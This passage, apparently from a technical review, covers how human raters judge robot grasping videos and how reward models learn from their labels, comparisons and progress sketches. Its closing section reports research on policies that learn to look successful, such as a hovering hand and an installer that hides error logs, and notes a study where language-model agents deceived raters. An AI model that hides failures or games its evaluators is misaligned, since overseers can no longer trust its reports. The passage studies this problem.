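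The difference between the two experiments is a reason not to rank the aids from one task. Hu and colleagues also studied the same cues in a manipulation task, because computer graphics of the time gave people a poor sense of when two objects were about to touch. Both studies resemble the rater's problem because they concern the last bit of distance before contact, but participants judged an approach, while a rater has to judge whether a grasp holds. Teleoperators also have an advantage over raters because they can move the hand a little and watch what happens.

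Stereo also needs a headset or a special screen. A depth image needs neither because it shows distance as colour, so the hovering gripper and the cube would have visibly different colours. Raters have to learn to read depth images, though, and depth cameras often fail on shiny or transparent objects. Once the fingers surround the object, both are at nearly the same distance, so they have nearly the same colour whether or not they touch.

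### Close-ups, replays and force readings

A close-up helps with small gaps only if it contains more detail. Enlarging a picture in which 1 mm takes up 0.6 pixels just produces a bigger blur. Moving the camera nearer adds detail, and so does cropping a high-resolution original before the software shrinks it for the rater. However, a close-up shows less of the scene. The camera 20 cm from the cube would miss much of a 10 cm lift, so the rater also needs a wider view of the same moment.

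Replaying the lift helps raters judge contact as well as depth. In the worked example, a cube lifted by 10 cm moves up 60 pixels in the front camera's picture, while a cube left on the table doesn't move. Raters can therefore see that the hovering hand hasn't grasped the cube as soon as the hand rises, unless it still hides the cube or the clip ends first. Slow motion can then show whether the object slips or swings.

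An experiment in *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) suggests that a few still frames are a poor substitute for the whole clip. An AI judge looked at the first frame of an episode and eight later frames, beginning when the gripper first stopped closing, and decided whether the robot had lifted the target. It confirmed only 68 per cent of the lifts that another judge had found in the whole clips. The other judge's errors may explain some of the difference, and neither judge was human. Still, a human who saw only those frames would also have missed whatever happened between them.

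Longer clips take more of the rater's time. Training the 2017 backflip took about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, or at most four seconds per pair on average. A clip that shows a lift and a three-second hold might last six seconds. Watching the two clips in each pair one after the other would take three hours for 900 pairs, without replays. Showing them side by side would save time but make it easier to miss a brief slip.

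The screen can also display a force reading from the gripper, which is the information that pictures most lack. A steady force during the lift suggests that the fingers are pressing on something, though possibly only on each other. But if the rater just repeats the reading, her judgment adds no independent evidence. One solution is to ask for a judgment from the video first, then show her the reading, let her revise her answer, and keep both answers.

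### How often raters agree

When people judge robot videos, researchers mostly report agreement, meaning how often two people give the same answer. The most relevant figure comes from *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which people labelled 6,500 attempts at 65 household actions in the RoboCasa365 simulator as successes or failures. They used the instruction, the initial scene and pictures of the final state from several cameras. A second annotator relabelled 1,000 of the attempts and gave the same answer for 95.4 per cent.

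Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. In Lyu and colleagues' data, 58 per cent of attempts were labelled successes. If the second annotator used the labels in the same proportion, chance agreement was 51 per cent and kappa was about 0.91.

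Kappa can look poor when nearly all the answers are the same, as *VABench* (2026), a test of spatial skills in AI systems, points out. Suppose two raters each call 95 per cent of attempts successful and agree on 95 per cent of them. Chance agreement is then 90.5 per cent, and kappa is only 0.47. Anyone comparing raters across studies needs the raw agreement and the share of successes alongside kappa.

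Raters agree less when clips are longer or the question is less clear. For *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators checked each of 914 AI-generated robot videos in two independent passes. Agreement on whether a clip contained a failure, measured by kappa, was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. Agreement was weaker on exactly when a physically implausible event began and ended. Generated videos can contain impossible events, such as an object changing shape, so these results may not apply to recordings of real robots.

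Annotators also disagree when they compare videos. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators watched 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings and chose the better execution. They were unanimous on 78.5 per cent of pairs in one setting and 80.0 per cent in the other, so any two of them agreed on about 86 per cent. Two thirds of the pairs contained either two successes or two failures, so the annotators often had to judge by smoothness or effort. That is a different question from whether the robot succeeded, so their disagreement doesn't show that comparisons are less reliable than pass-or-fail labels.

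Ratings of quality can also be consistent. Eight people scored 800 videos from 1 to 5 for *BOT-Scale* (2026). The correlation for single raters was 0.821, and the reliability of the eight-person average was 0.959. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), the reliability of a single rater was 0.88 among ten experts, but the researchers had told them whether each attempt succeeded. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers reached a kappa of 0.85 when sorting attempts already known to be successful into three levels of quality. These last two results are weak evidence of how well people recognise a false success.

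### Agreement is not accuracy

Averaging several raters' judgments removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error they all make because they see the same misleading picture. If eight people watch the hovering gripper from the front and all believe it has the cube, their ratings will agree and the average will still be wrong.

The figure from Lyu and colleagues sets a minimum for the annotators' error rate, but no maximum. On the 4.6 per cent of attempts where the two annotators disagreed, one of them must have been wrong, so their average error was at least 2.3 per cent. If both annotators had also mistaken failures for successes on another 5 per cent of attempts, their agreement would be the same, but their average error would be at least 7.3 per cent. Several camera views make such shared errors less likely, but comparing two raters can't detect them.

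To measure the real error in human labels, someone has to compare them with a reliable physical record. Lyu and colleagues compared their labels with the simulator's own success checks, and the two agreed on only 69.09 per cent of attempts. The checks accepted 22.32 per cent of the attempts people called failures and rejected 37.16 per cent of those people called successes. The checks were often wrong, so these figures don't measure human error. One check accepted a mug lying on its side under a coffee dispenser, and another accepted a blender lid that didn't cover the opening.

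The disagreement is still much larger than the change Song and colleagues saw when they repaired faulty checkers, which altered at most 9.1 per cent of verdicts. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and policies differed. Faulty code may explain most of the gap, or people may have read the instructions more strictly in some cases and more generously in others. Checking a sample of disagreements against the recorded forces and positions would help settle this, at least for actions where contact matters.

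In tests on physical robots, a person's judgment often serves as the record of whether a grasp succeeded. *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025) relied on a person to observe whether the gripper held the object securely in its real-world grasping tests, because contact was difficult to detect automatically. The observer's mistakes therefore affect the reported success rate and can't be detected from the data.

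### Judges in the same room

An observer beside the robot has better evidence than someone watching a recording, because she sees depth with both eyes, can walk around the table and may hear an object drop. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent example of in-person judging. Evaluators at seven universities compared seven general-purpose policies on the same type of robot arm, choosing their own tasks and scenes.

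For each comparison, a central server picked two policies, and the evaluator was not told which ones. The evaluator arranged the objects, wrote an instruction, ran the first policy, restored the scene as closely as possible and ran the second. She then gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the policy she preferred and explained why in her own words. The project collected 612 comparisons. Evaluators also scored the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts.

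In 11 per cent of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. Either the scores were equal and the evaluator still preferred one policy, or the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score. In one case, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but one seemed to drop it early and had to pick it up again. The evaluator gave both full marks for progress but preferred the policy that didn't have to pick it up again. In another, two policies that almost completed the task got equal scores, but the evaluator preferred the one that moved more decisively, since the other seemed to have got that far by chance after several attempts.

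A preference therefore reflects more than whether the robot succeeded. This is useful for choosing a robot but makes comparisons harder to use as a measure of grasping. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide what to prefer. A team that wants to know whether the robot held the object should ask evaluators that separately.

RoboArena's rankings matched a reference ranking better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did. The reference came from the average progress scores over all 4,284 attempts, so it too depended on human judgment. The result supports using many varied comparisons to rank policies, but it doesn't measure how often an evaluator misjudged an attempt. Atreya and colleagues also don't report how closely two evaluators would agree on the same attempt.

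According to Navasardyan and colleagues, ArmnetBench has an operator beside the robot score each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed, while ManipulationNet has a central committee verify every submitted performance. The committee applies one standard to everyone, but the operator can see better whether the fingers touch the object.

### When the rater can't tell

Allowing raters to answer "can't tell" should reduce guessing. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts are clear and raters judge 95 per cent of them correctly, while the contact is hidden in the other 20 and raters can only guess. If they have to answer every time, they will be right about 86 times. If they answer "can't tell" for exactly the 20 hidden cases, their accuracy on the rest is 95 per cent. They know no more about the hidden grasps than before, but the team can now see which recordings need another view or an instrument reading.

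An agreement figure that leaves out undecided cases is misleading unless the number of those cases is also given. In *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation*, a person who didn't know which method had produced the pictures agreed with the AI judge on 44 of 46 "decided" sets of frames, but this excludes the undecided sets, where agreement matters most. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their benchmark by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous, which made the test cleaner but easier than judging a robot's unfiltered output.

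The option also has a weakness that no instruction can fully remove, because a rater uses it only when she notices that something is missing. From the front, the hovering gripper in the worked example looks like a clear grasp. Checklist questions about whether she can see the space under the object, and whether she can see the fingers on it, make her more likely to notice than a general invitation to admit doubt does.

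No published experiment appears to measure how often raters misjudge robot grasps with and without a visual aid, or with and without a "can't tell" option. The case for each aid rests on geometry and on research with other kinds of viewers. Geometry can show that a side view contains the missing information, but we would need an experiment to find out how many raters use it.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple in a simulator. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) shows one way to produce the recordings. Its simulated robots transferred a cube or inserted a peg while the program randomly shifted and turned the object and changed its friction. The study kept only attempts that a simple check of the robot's own sensors had flagged as successes, and determined the true outcome from the object's position. It compared how well different kinds of sensor data exposed the false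 successes. A study of raters could show people the same attempts with different visual aids.

If an aid cut the share of failures that raters accept from 20 to 10 per cent, about 200 independent judgments of failed attempts with the aid and 200 without it would usually be enough to detect the difference. Adding an equal number of successes, so that raters couldn't simply answer "failure" every time, would bring the total to 800 judgments, fewer than the 900 comparisons used to train the backflip. The failures should include hands that hover in front of the object as well as ordinary slips, since an aid that helps raters spot one may not help them spot the other.

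## Collecting human judgments and learning a reward from them

A rater can say whether a grasp succeeded, score it, pick the better of two attempts, or draw a curve of the robot's progress. Each kind of answer has a different loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model fits the answers. Training adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible.

### Pass or fail

Researchers call a reward model trained on pass-or-fail labels a success classifier. It outputs the probability *p* that an attempt, or a single camera image from it, shows a success. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* if the rater said "success" and −ln(1 − *p*) if she said "failure". For an attempt she labeled a success, the loss is 0.11 if *p* was 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* was 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore add much more to the loss than mistakes with *p* near 0.5.

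In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) turned the classifier's probability of success into a reward by taking its logarithm, which is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01, −0.7 at 0.5 and −0.01 at 0.99. The reward rises as the picture begins to resemble a success, so the robot gets some guidance before it first succeeds. To make the rise smoother, they also trained the classifier on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

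Pass-or-fail labels suit grasping when the team has a clear definition of success and the recording shows whether the attempt met it. The rater watches one clip per label instead of the two needed for a comparison, which halves the viewing time. But the labels don't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, so if an untrained robot fails 200 times in a row, all 200 attempts get the same label.

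### Ratings

A rating can separate a firm grasp from one that is about to slip. Regression learns the reward by fitting a function that predicts the rating from measurements of the attempt. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) used Gaussian process regression, which predicts similar ratings for similar attempts and gives every prediction a margin of error. The method also treats part of each rating as random noise and estimates how large that part is.

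Suppose an expert has rated a single grasp at 800, and the variance assumed for the noise is a tenth of that assumed for the ratings themselves. The model's length scale is the distance between grasps over which ratings are assumed to change noticeably. The predicted rating is 441 for a new grasp one length scale away from the rated one. At three length scales it is 8, close to the default of zero, and the prediction is about as uncertain as it would be with no ratings.

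Daniel and colleagues tested the method on a real five-fingered hand that had to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal bars. The robot had no camera, and its reward model received only the force at each fingertip, calculated from the joint torques. When the software needed a rating, the robot repeated the grasp for the expert, who gave it a number between −1,000 and 1,000. Each rating therefore took up both the robot's and the expert's time, and a repeated grasp may not match the original exactly.

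The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials. It learned to lift the box and keep it upright in all three, after 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial needed more because a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts. The robot had to find another grasp, which produced forces unlike any the expert had rated.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple reward based on a target total force across the fingers. With it, the robot picked up the box reliably in two trials and in 10 of the last 15 attempts of the third, but it didn't keep the box in its original orientation. If success means only lifting and holding the box, the hand-written reward did nearly as well as the learned one. From the ratings, the robot mainly learned a preference about orientation that would have been hard to express in terms of force.

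Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) describe the same experiment in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* and state that the experts were the authors. Three trials with raters who had designed the method show that a few ratings can be enough, but not that ordinary raters would do as well. The choice of sensor also matters. A hovering hand registers no force at its fingertips, so this reward model could easily have told hovering apart from a grasp if the expert had rated hovering badly.

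The team also trained the robot to grasp a wooden pestle, using only the ratings they had collected for the box. The robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably in the one trial they ran. A reward based on forces can carry over to an object that looks quite different, although the pestle needed similar forces to the box.

Daniel and colleagues chose ratings partly because they carry more information than comparisons. They cite a review by the psychologist George Miller, which found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, or about 3 to 15 distinguishable levels, when they judge something along one dimension. Picking the better of two attempts conveys at most one bit. But the extra information is useful only if a rater uses the scale consistently from day to day. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially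 for simulated robots.

### Comparisons

A reward model can learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians developed to turn the results of paired contests into scores. If the model gives two clips total rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

P = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

The loss is again the cross-entropy, with the rater's choice as the label. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. If the rater answers "can't tell", the software leaves the pair out of the training data.

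Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to account for careless mistakes by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. The table shows the effect.

| Difference in reward | Better clip chosen, basic formula | Better clip chosen, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
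| 4 | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

Without the adjustment, one slip can distort the model. If a rater presses the wrong button on a pair whose rewards differ by 10, the loss is about 10 under the basic formula but only 3 under the adjusted one. The adjustment doesn't help if raters make the same mistake every time, because a consistent mistake looks the same as a preference in the data.

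The formula uses only the difference between two clips' rewards, so adding 5 to every clip's reward would leave all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one attempt is better than another, but not that either succeeded. To measure the success rate, a team that trains a grasping robot this way also needs pass-or-fail judgments or instrument readings.

The advantage of comparisons is that raters can judge between two failures. A hand that nudges the object is closer to grasping it than one that never gets near, and a rater can say so long before any grasp succeeds. Singh and colleagues argue that comparisons are often hard early in training, when all attempts may be equally bad. Both points probably hold for some pairs, and the difficulty they describe arises when neither hand gets near the object.

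In Christiano and colleagues' main robot experiment, people made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated tasks, taking 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, or 35 to 58 minutes per task. The policies trained on these comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with each task's own reward formula, but training on the comparisons was less stable. Human answers were 50 to 100 percent as efficient as error-free answers that a program generated from the formula.

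On a task with a walking robot called Ant, human answers worked better than the error-free ones. The raters' instructions were to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance helped. But each result with human raters comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Clip length also affects how long judging takes. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while to understand what was happening in very short clips, and that for longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which raters no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening.

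### Progress curves

A rater can also mark progress throughout an attempt. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), people drew a curve of the robot's progress beneath a video, on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 1. A green zone at the top of the scale meant that the robot had achieved the goal. Raters could drag the cursor back and forth through the video while drawing, and could label hundreds of frames a minute.

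The raters agreed well on which moments of an attempt were better than others, but they used the scale differently. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model with two rules that don't require it to reproduce the exact curve.

1. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one moment than at another moment in the same attempt, the model's score should be at least 0.1 higher too.
2. If the curve is above 0.85, the moment counts as a success and the model should score it at 0.9 or more. If the curve is below 0.85, the score should be 0.7 or less.

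The loss adds up how far the scores fall short of these margins, with the success rule weighted ten times as heavily as the ranking rule. This combines some of the strengths of comparisons and pass-or-fail labels, because the model learns both that reaching towards a block is better than moving away from it and which moments count as success.

People sketched rewards for 894 attempts at lifting a green block, out of about 37,900 recorded attempts at various tasks. An attempt lasted up to 20 seconds, or 200 frames. At 200 frames a minute, the sketches would have taken about 15 hours. The reward model then scored all the recordings, and the researchers trained the policy on them without running the robot.

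The robot lifted ordinary green blocks in 80 per cent of test attempts and green objects it had never seen in 50 per cent. For stacking a green object on a red one, with 1,201 sketched attempts, the success rates were 60 and 40 per cent. Each test used ten starting positions. If the robot tried each position once, 80 per cent means eight successes out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. In a larger test of 50 attempts, after 585 sketches, the robot lifted a cloth 74 per cent of the time.

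Cabi and colleagues cite earlier work as a baseline, with success rates of 64 per cent for lifting and 35 per cent for stacking, but that work used different equipment. Their own comparisons kept the reward model fixed and changed the policy's training data or algorithm. For example, when they trained the lifting policy only on lifting attempts, its success rate fell to zero. The experiment shows that sketches can support a working policy, but not that they work better than simpler labels.

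A curve may give more detail than a single short grasp requires. It is more useful when the task has stages, or when an object slips halfway through and the rater can mark the moment. Cabi and colleagues also warn that the method suits tasks where people can reliably compare two moments. Walking is a poor fit because the robot keeps returning to the same positions.

### Choosing which attempts to show

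Raters can judge only a small share of the attempts, so the software should pick the ones whose labels will help most, an approach called active learning. Daniel and colleagues' grasping system selected attempts that might be better than the best one so far, and requested ratings for them only if the reward model's uncertainty was well above the usual noise in the ratings. In a simulated reaching task, raising this threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 times the noise cut rating requests by about half and moderately reduced performance.

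A model can be uncertain about an attempt that no longer matters, for instance because the policy has stopped making such movements. The 2015 paper by Daniel and colleagues introduced a rule to avoid asking about these attempts. The software calculates how the policy would change if the expert rated an attempt higher or lower than predicted, and asks for a rating only if the change would be large enough. When a simulated robot learned to swing a pendulum upright, this rule needed less than half as many ratings as the earlier one. A real robot learned the same task with about eight ratings per trial, but the researchers didn't test the earlier rule on it.

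Christiano and colleagues measured uncertainty with an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement shows where the models have too little data, because each then generalizes differently. But in tests with computer-generated answers, this method did worse than random selection on some tasks.

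An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members have learned. If raters approved of the hovering hand every time they saw it, all three models would give it similarly high scores, and the software would be unlikely to show it to raters again. The Gaussian process has the same weakness, because its uncertainty shrinks around every rated attempt, even if the rating is wrong.

Singh and colleagues used a different rule because they were more worried about false successes than about gaps in the data. At fixed intervals, their software showed the user the unlabelled image that the classifier rated most likely to show success. This worked better than asking about images with probabilities near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Training pushes the policy towards states with high scores, so an image wrongly given a probability of 0.98 does more damage than one given 0.5, but a rule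 based on uncertainty would skip the 0.98 image.

Under Singh and colleagues' rule, the user would review an image of a hovering hand as soon as it scored well, but this helps only if the user can see the gap between the hand and the object. The rule also does little to find missed successes, because the software never shows the user images to which the classifier gives very low scores.

### Asking throughout training

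A reward model can fail when the policy reaches situations that no rater has judged, as the endless Pong rallies showed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal.

They normally asked raters questions less often as training went on, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps completed. Each doubling of the training time therefore had the same number of questions, with as many between steps 1 million and 2 million as between 2 million and 4 million. The model learns the basics early, but raters still see what the policy does later.

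Cabi and colleagues found the same problem on a real robot. Their early policies often exploited what they called "delusions", high scores that the reward model gave to unwanted behaviour. A person then sketched rewards for some of these attempts, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Two or three rounds were usually enough. In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded.

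They also ran the whole loop continuously to train a robot to insert a USB key into a computer. Training began with 100 sketched demonstrations, and a person added about 65 sketches along the way. The robot reached a success rate of over 80 per cent within eight hours, averaged over three runs. The person had to notice bad behaviour to correct it, which is easier when a robot drops a block than when its hand appears to hold one.

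### Where the examples of failure come from

A success classifier needs examples of failure as well as success. A user can photograph a mug on its coaster from a few angles, but not every way a robot might fail to put it there. Singh and colleagues point out that a policy can exploit the classifier by reaching states unlike any of the training examples, which the classifier then wrongly labels as successes. A fixed set of failure examples prevents this only if it covers everything the robot might do.

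One solution is to take the failures from the robot's own attempts. Singh and colleagues adapted an earlier method called VICE, which trains the classifier to distinguish the user's success images from the states the policy reaches. Every state the policy reaches counts as a negative example, even a real success. The method can still work because real successes also appear among the positive examples. A state the classifier wrongly scores as a success appears only among the negatives, so its score soon drops, provided its camera image differs from that of a real success.

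They tested this method and the user queries, separately and together, on three tasks with a real robot arm. The robot had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. For each task, the user supplied 80 images of successful outcomes. For the methods with queries, the user then also gave 25, 50 and 75 labels respectively, fewer than one for every 200 steps of training. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

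| Training of the classifier | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With user queries | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| With the policy's own states as negatives | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The baseline, a fixed classifier, failed on every task. Combining queries with negatives from the policy's states worked on all of them after between 90 minutes and 4 hours of robot time. Ten trials per task are too few for precise success rates, but the difference between 0 and 100 per cent is too large to be chance. The few dozen queries catch the highest-scoring mistakes, and the policy's states add thousands of negatives that nobody has to label.

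None of the three physical tasks required the robot to pick anything up, and it already held the cloth and the book at the start. The closest test of grasping was in a simulator, where an arm had to lift a tennis ball and hold it 20 centimetres above a table. The combined method clearly did best over five runs, and the fixed classifier failed in most of them. A successful lift moves the ball to a visibly different place, so this task doesn't test whether the classifier could recognise a failure that looks like a success either.

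Human demonstrations should be checked before they are used as positive examples. Cabi and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of their demonstrations, in which a person controlled the robot remotely, did not complete the task. A classifier trained with all of them labelled as successes would learn to classify some failures as successes.

### How success labels train robots now

The studies up to 2019 established the main methods, and more recent systems combine success labels with other human help. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. A person first steers the robot through successes and failures to train a success classifier, then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. While the robot practises, the classifier supplies the reward, and the person takes over when the robot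 gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from.

The classifier typically learns from 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which take about five minutes to collect. The examples are individual moments from about ten runs of the robot, so they vary far less than 1,200 separate attempts would. The classifier is generally over 95 per cent accurate on test data, but if those data contain the same mix of examples, a classifier that always predicted "failure" would score 83 per cent.

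A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy would also be risky if its errors were spread evenly over the robot's movements, because it checks each moment. If it wrongly accepted 1 per cent of failed moments, each independently, a failed attempt of 100 moments would have a 63 per cent chance of earning a reward at some point. Real errors tend to cluster in similar images, so the true figure would differ. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples when they notice the classifier producing false positives or false negatives.

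HIL-SERL succeeded in 100 per cent of test attempts on every task, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on most of them. Imitation learning, in which a policy copies human demonstrations, averaged 49.7 per cent with the same amount of human data. In the task most relevant to grasping, the robot had to pick up a USB connector lying on a table, insert it into a slot and let go. Imitation learning succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts at this task.

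The classifier here is mostly fixed before training, the arrangement that failed in all of Singh and colleagues' physical tasks. Several differences may explain why it worked here. A person supplied the negative examples and could deliberately include near misses, and the demonstrations and corrections kept the robot close to sensible behaviour. Luo and colleagues also added side cameras when the wrist cameras didn't show enough. In the USB task, success also required the connector to be in the slot after the gripper had let go, so only appearing to hold it would not have counted.

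Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains a much larger model using labels for whole attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The model then practises folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. Each attempt gets one label, success or failure, although an attempt can last several minutes. Some attempts also include corrections from a person who briefly takes control.

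To work out which movements contributed to the result, the system turns the label into a reward for every time step. Each step gets a reward of −1 except the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative reward if it failed. A second model, called the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come. In an attempt that is going well, this is roughly minus the number of steps left until success.

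The system can then score any short stretch of movement. Suppose the value function predicts that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 200. That is 50 fewer than expected, so the movement has an advantage of +50. If the robot has instead fumbled a shirt and the prediction is now 320, the advantage is −70. The researchers tag each movement as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and train the policy on all of them. Human corrections always get a positive tag. During later attempts, the robot receives the instruction with the positive tag, which makes it favour the better movements.

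This practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and cut the failure rate by more than half, both for espresso and for the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. These gains came from the labels, the corrections and the training method together, so they don't show how much the success labels contributed.

People also judged the attempts used to measure the final success rates, so any failure they consistently mistook for success would count as an improvement. Such mistakes are unlikely with a folded shirt, which stays on the table for anyone to inspect after the robot lets go. A grasp is harder to check afterwards because the evidence disappears when the gripper opens.

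## Why training on judgments can favour the appearance of success

Raters watch a recording and can report only what they believe happened. A reward model fitted to their answers therefore scores how good an attempt looks, and training raises that score. This is harmless as long as the attempts that look best are the best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what happens when they are not. It mentions the hovering hand of 2017 as an early case of evaluators misreading what they saw.

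### True and apparent value

In Lang and colleagues' model, every attempt has a true return, the total reward it deserves given everything that happened. The rater sees only part of what happened, so she forms a belief from the recording, assigning a probability to each course of events that might have produced it. The apparent return is the average of the true returns for those courses of events, weighted by their probabilities. If a successful grasp is worth 1 and a failure 0, the apparent return is the probability she gives to success.

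When the evaluator compares two attempts, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with apparent returns in place of true ones. Standard training software doesn't correct for this, so with enough comparisons it recovers the apparent return of every attempt, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. The best policy according to the reward model is then the one with the highest average apparent return.

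Lang and colleagues define two errors for each attempt:

- overestimation error = apparent return − true return, or 0 if that is negative
- underestimation error = true return − apparent return, or 0 if that is negative

If a rater gives a 0.8 probability that the hand is holding the ball, the overestimation error is 0.8 if the hand is only hovering, and the underestimation error is 0.2 if the grasp is real.

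Two kinds of failure follow, both defined by comparison with a reference policy, here the policy that is truly best. In deceptive inflation, a policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the reference. In overjustification, a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower true return, so it gives up true return to be underestimated less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor on last week's work, which leaves the supervisor better informed but leaves them no time to plan.

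A grasping robot could overjustify too. Suppose it lifts objects successfully in 60 per cent of attempts, but its hand hides the contact, so raters assign a successful lift only a 0.7 probability of being successful. The average apparent return is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A second policy turns each lifted object in front of the camera until raters are certain the grasp succeeded, but this causes more drops, and it succeeds in only 50 per cent of attempts. Its apparent return is 0.50, so training favours it.

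### The theorem

Lang and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest apparent return that isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly best policy with a lower apparent return.

The result follows from the definitions. For any policy, the average apparent return minus the average true return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error (deceptive inflation) or a lower underestimation error (overjustification).

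The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same recording, that raters choose according to the formula, and that their beliefs about a recording don't depend on which policy made it. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and a training algorithm that finds the policy with the highest score. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the rater optimistic, and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Real training often stops well short of the highest-scoring policy, so the theorem describes what the score rewards but doesn't predict what a particular run will produce.

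A few false successes don't prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues give examples in which raters overestimate the best available policy, and others in which they underestimate a worse one.

### An installer that hides its errors

The experiments in the same paper use software instead of robots. In the first, a program installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log. If the program suppresses error messages, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt.

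Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11. A CUDA failure visible in the log brings the total to −4, and a hidden one brings it to −5. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time and, when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks a hidden failure is as likely as no attempt. Lang and colleagues' formulas then give these averages.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return |
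|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

With these values, training favours hiding errors unless the rater assigns a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. In another run the CUDA installation worked only one time in ten, so the best policy was to install the drivers and stop. But when the log didn't mention CUDA, the rater was 90 per cent sure that a failed installation had been hidden, which gave this policy an apparent return of −4.4. Training instead produced a policy that attempted the installation and logged any errors, for a true return of −2.5. This is overjustification, because the program attempted an installation that was likely to fail in order to give the rater a clear log.

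Results were similar in a second problem, where the log could omit a successful installation. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four settings that Lang and colleagues report in detail. When they varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties, the chosen behaviour matched their predictions at every point in the first problem and at all but four points in the second. The rater was a formula, and the reward model used its exact choice probabilities, so the results confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how people judge.

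*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports related evidence from experiments with larger systems, language-model agents whose raters couldn't see some of their actions. Training for task success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100 per cent in all three tasks. The paper's training method brought it close to zero, so hidden actions don't make deception inevitable.

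### Hovering against grasping

The same reasoning shows when a robot will learn to hover. Suppose one policy tries to grasp a ball and succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts. The rest are obvious misses, which raters score as 0. Another policy moves the hand between the camera and the ball, and the picture looks right in 95 per cent of attempts. Let *g* be the rater's belief that the robot has the ball when she watches a real grasp, and *h* her belief when she watches a hovering hand that looks right. The average scores are

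grasping: 0.60 × *g*

hovering: 0.95 × *h*

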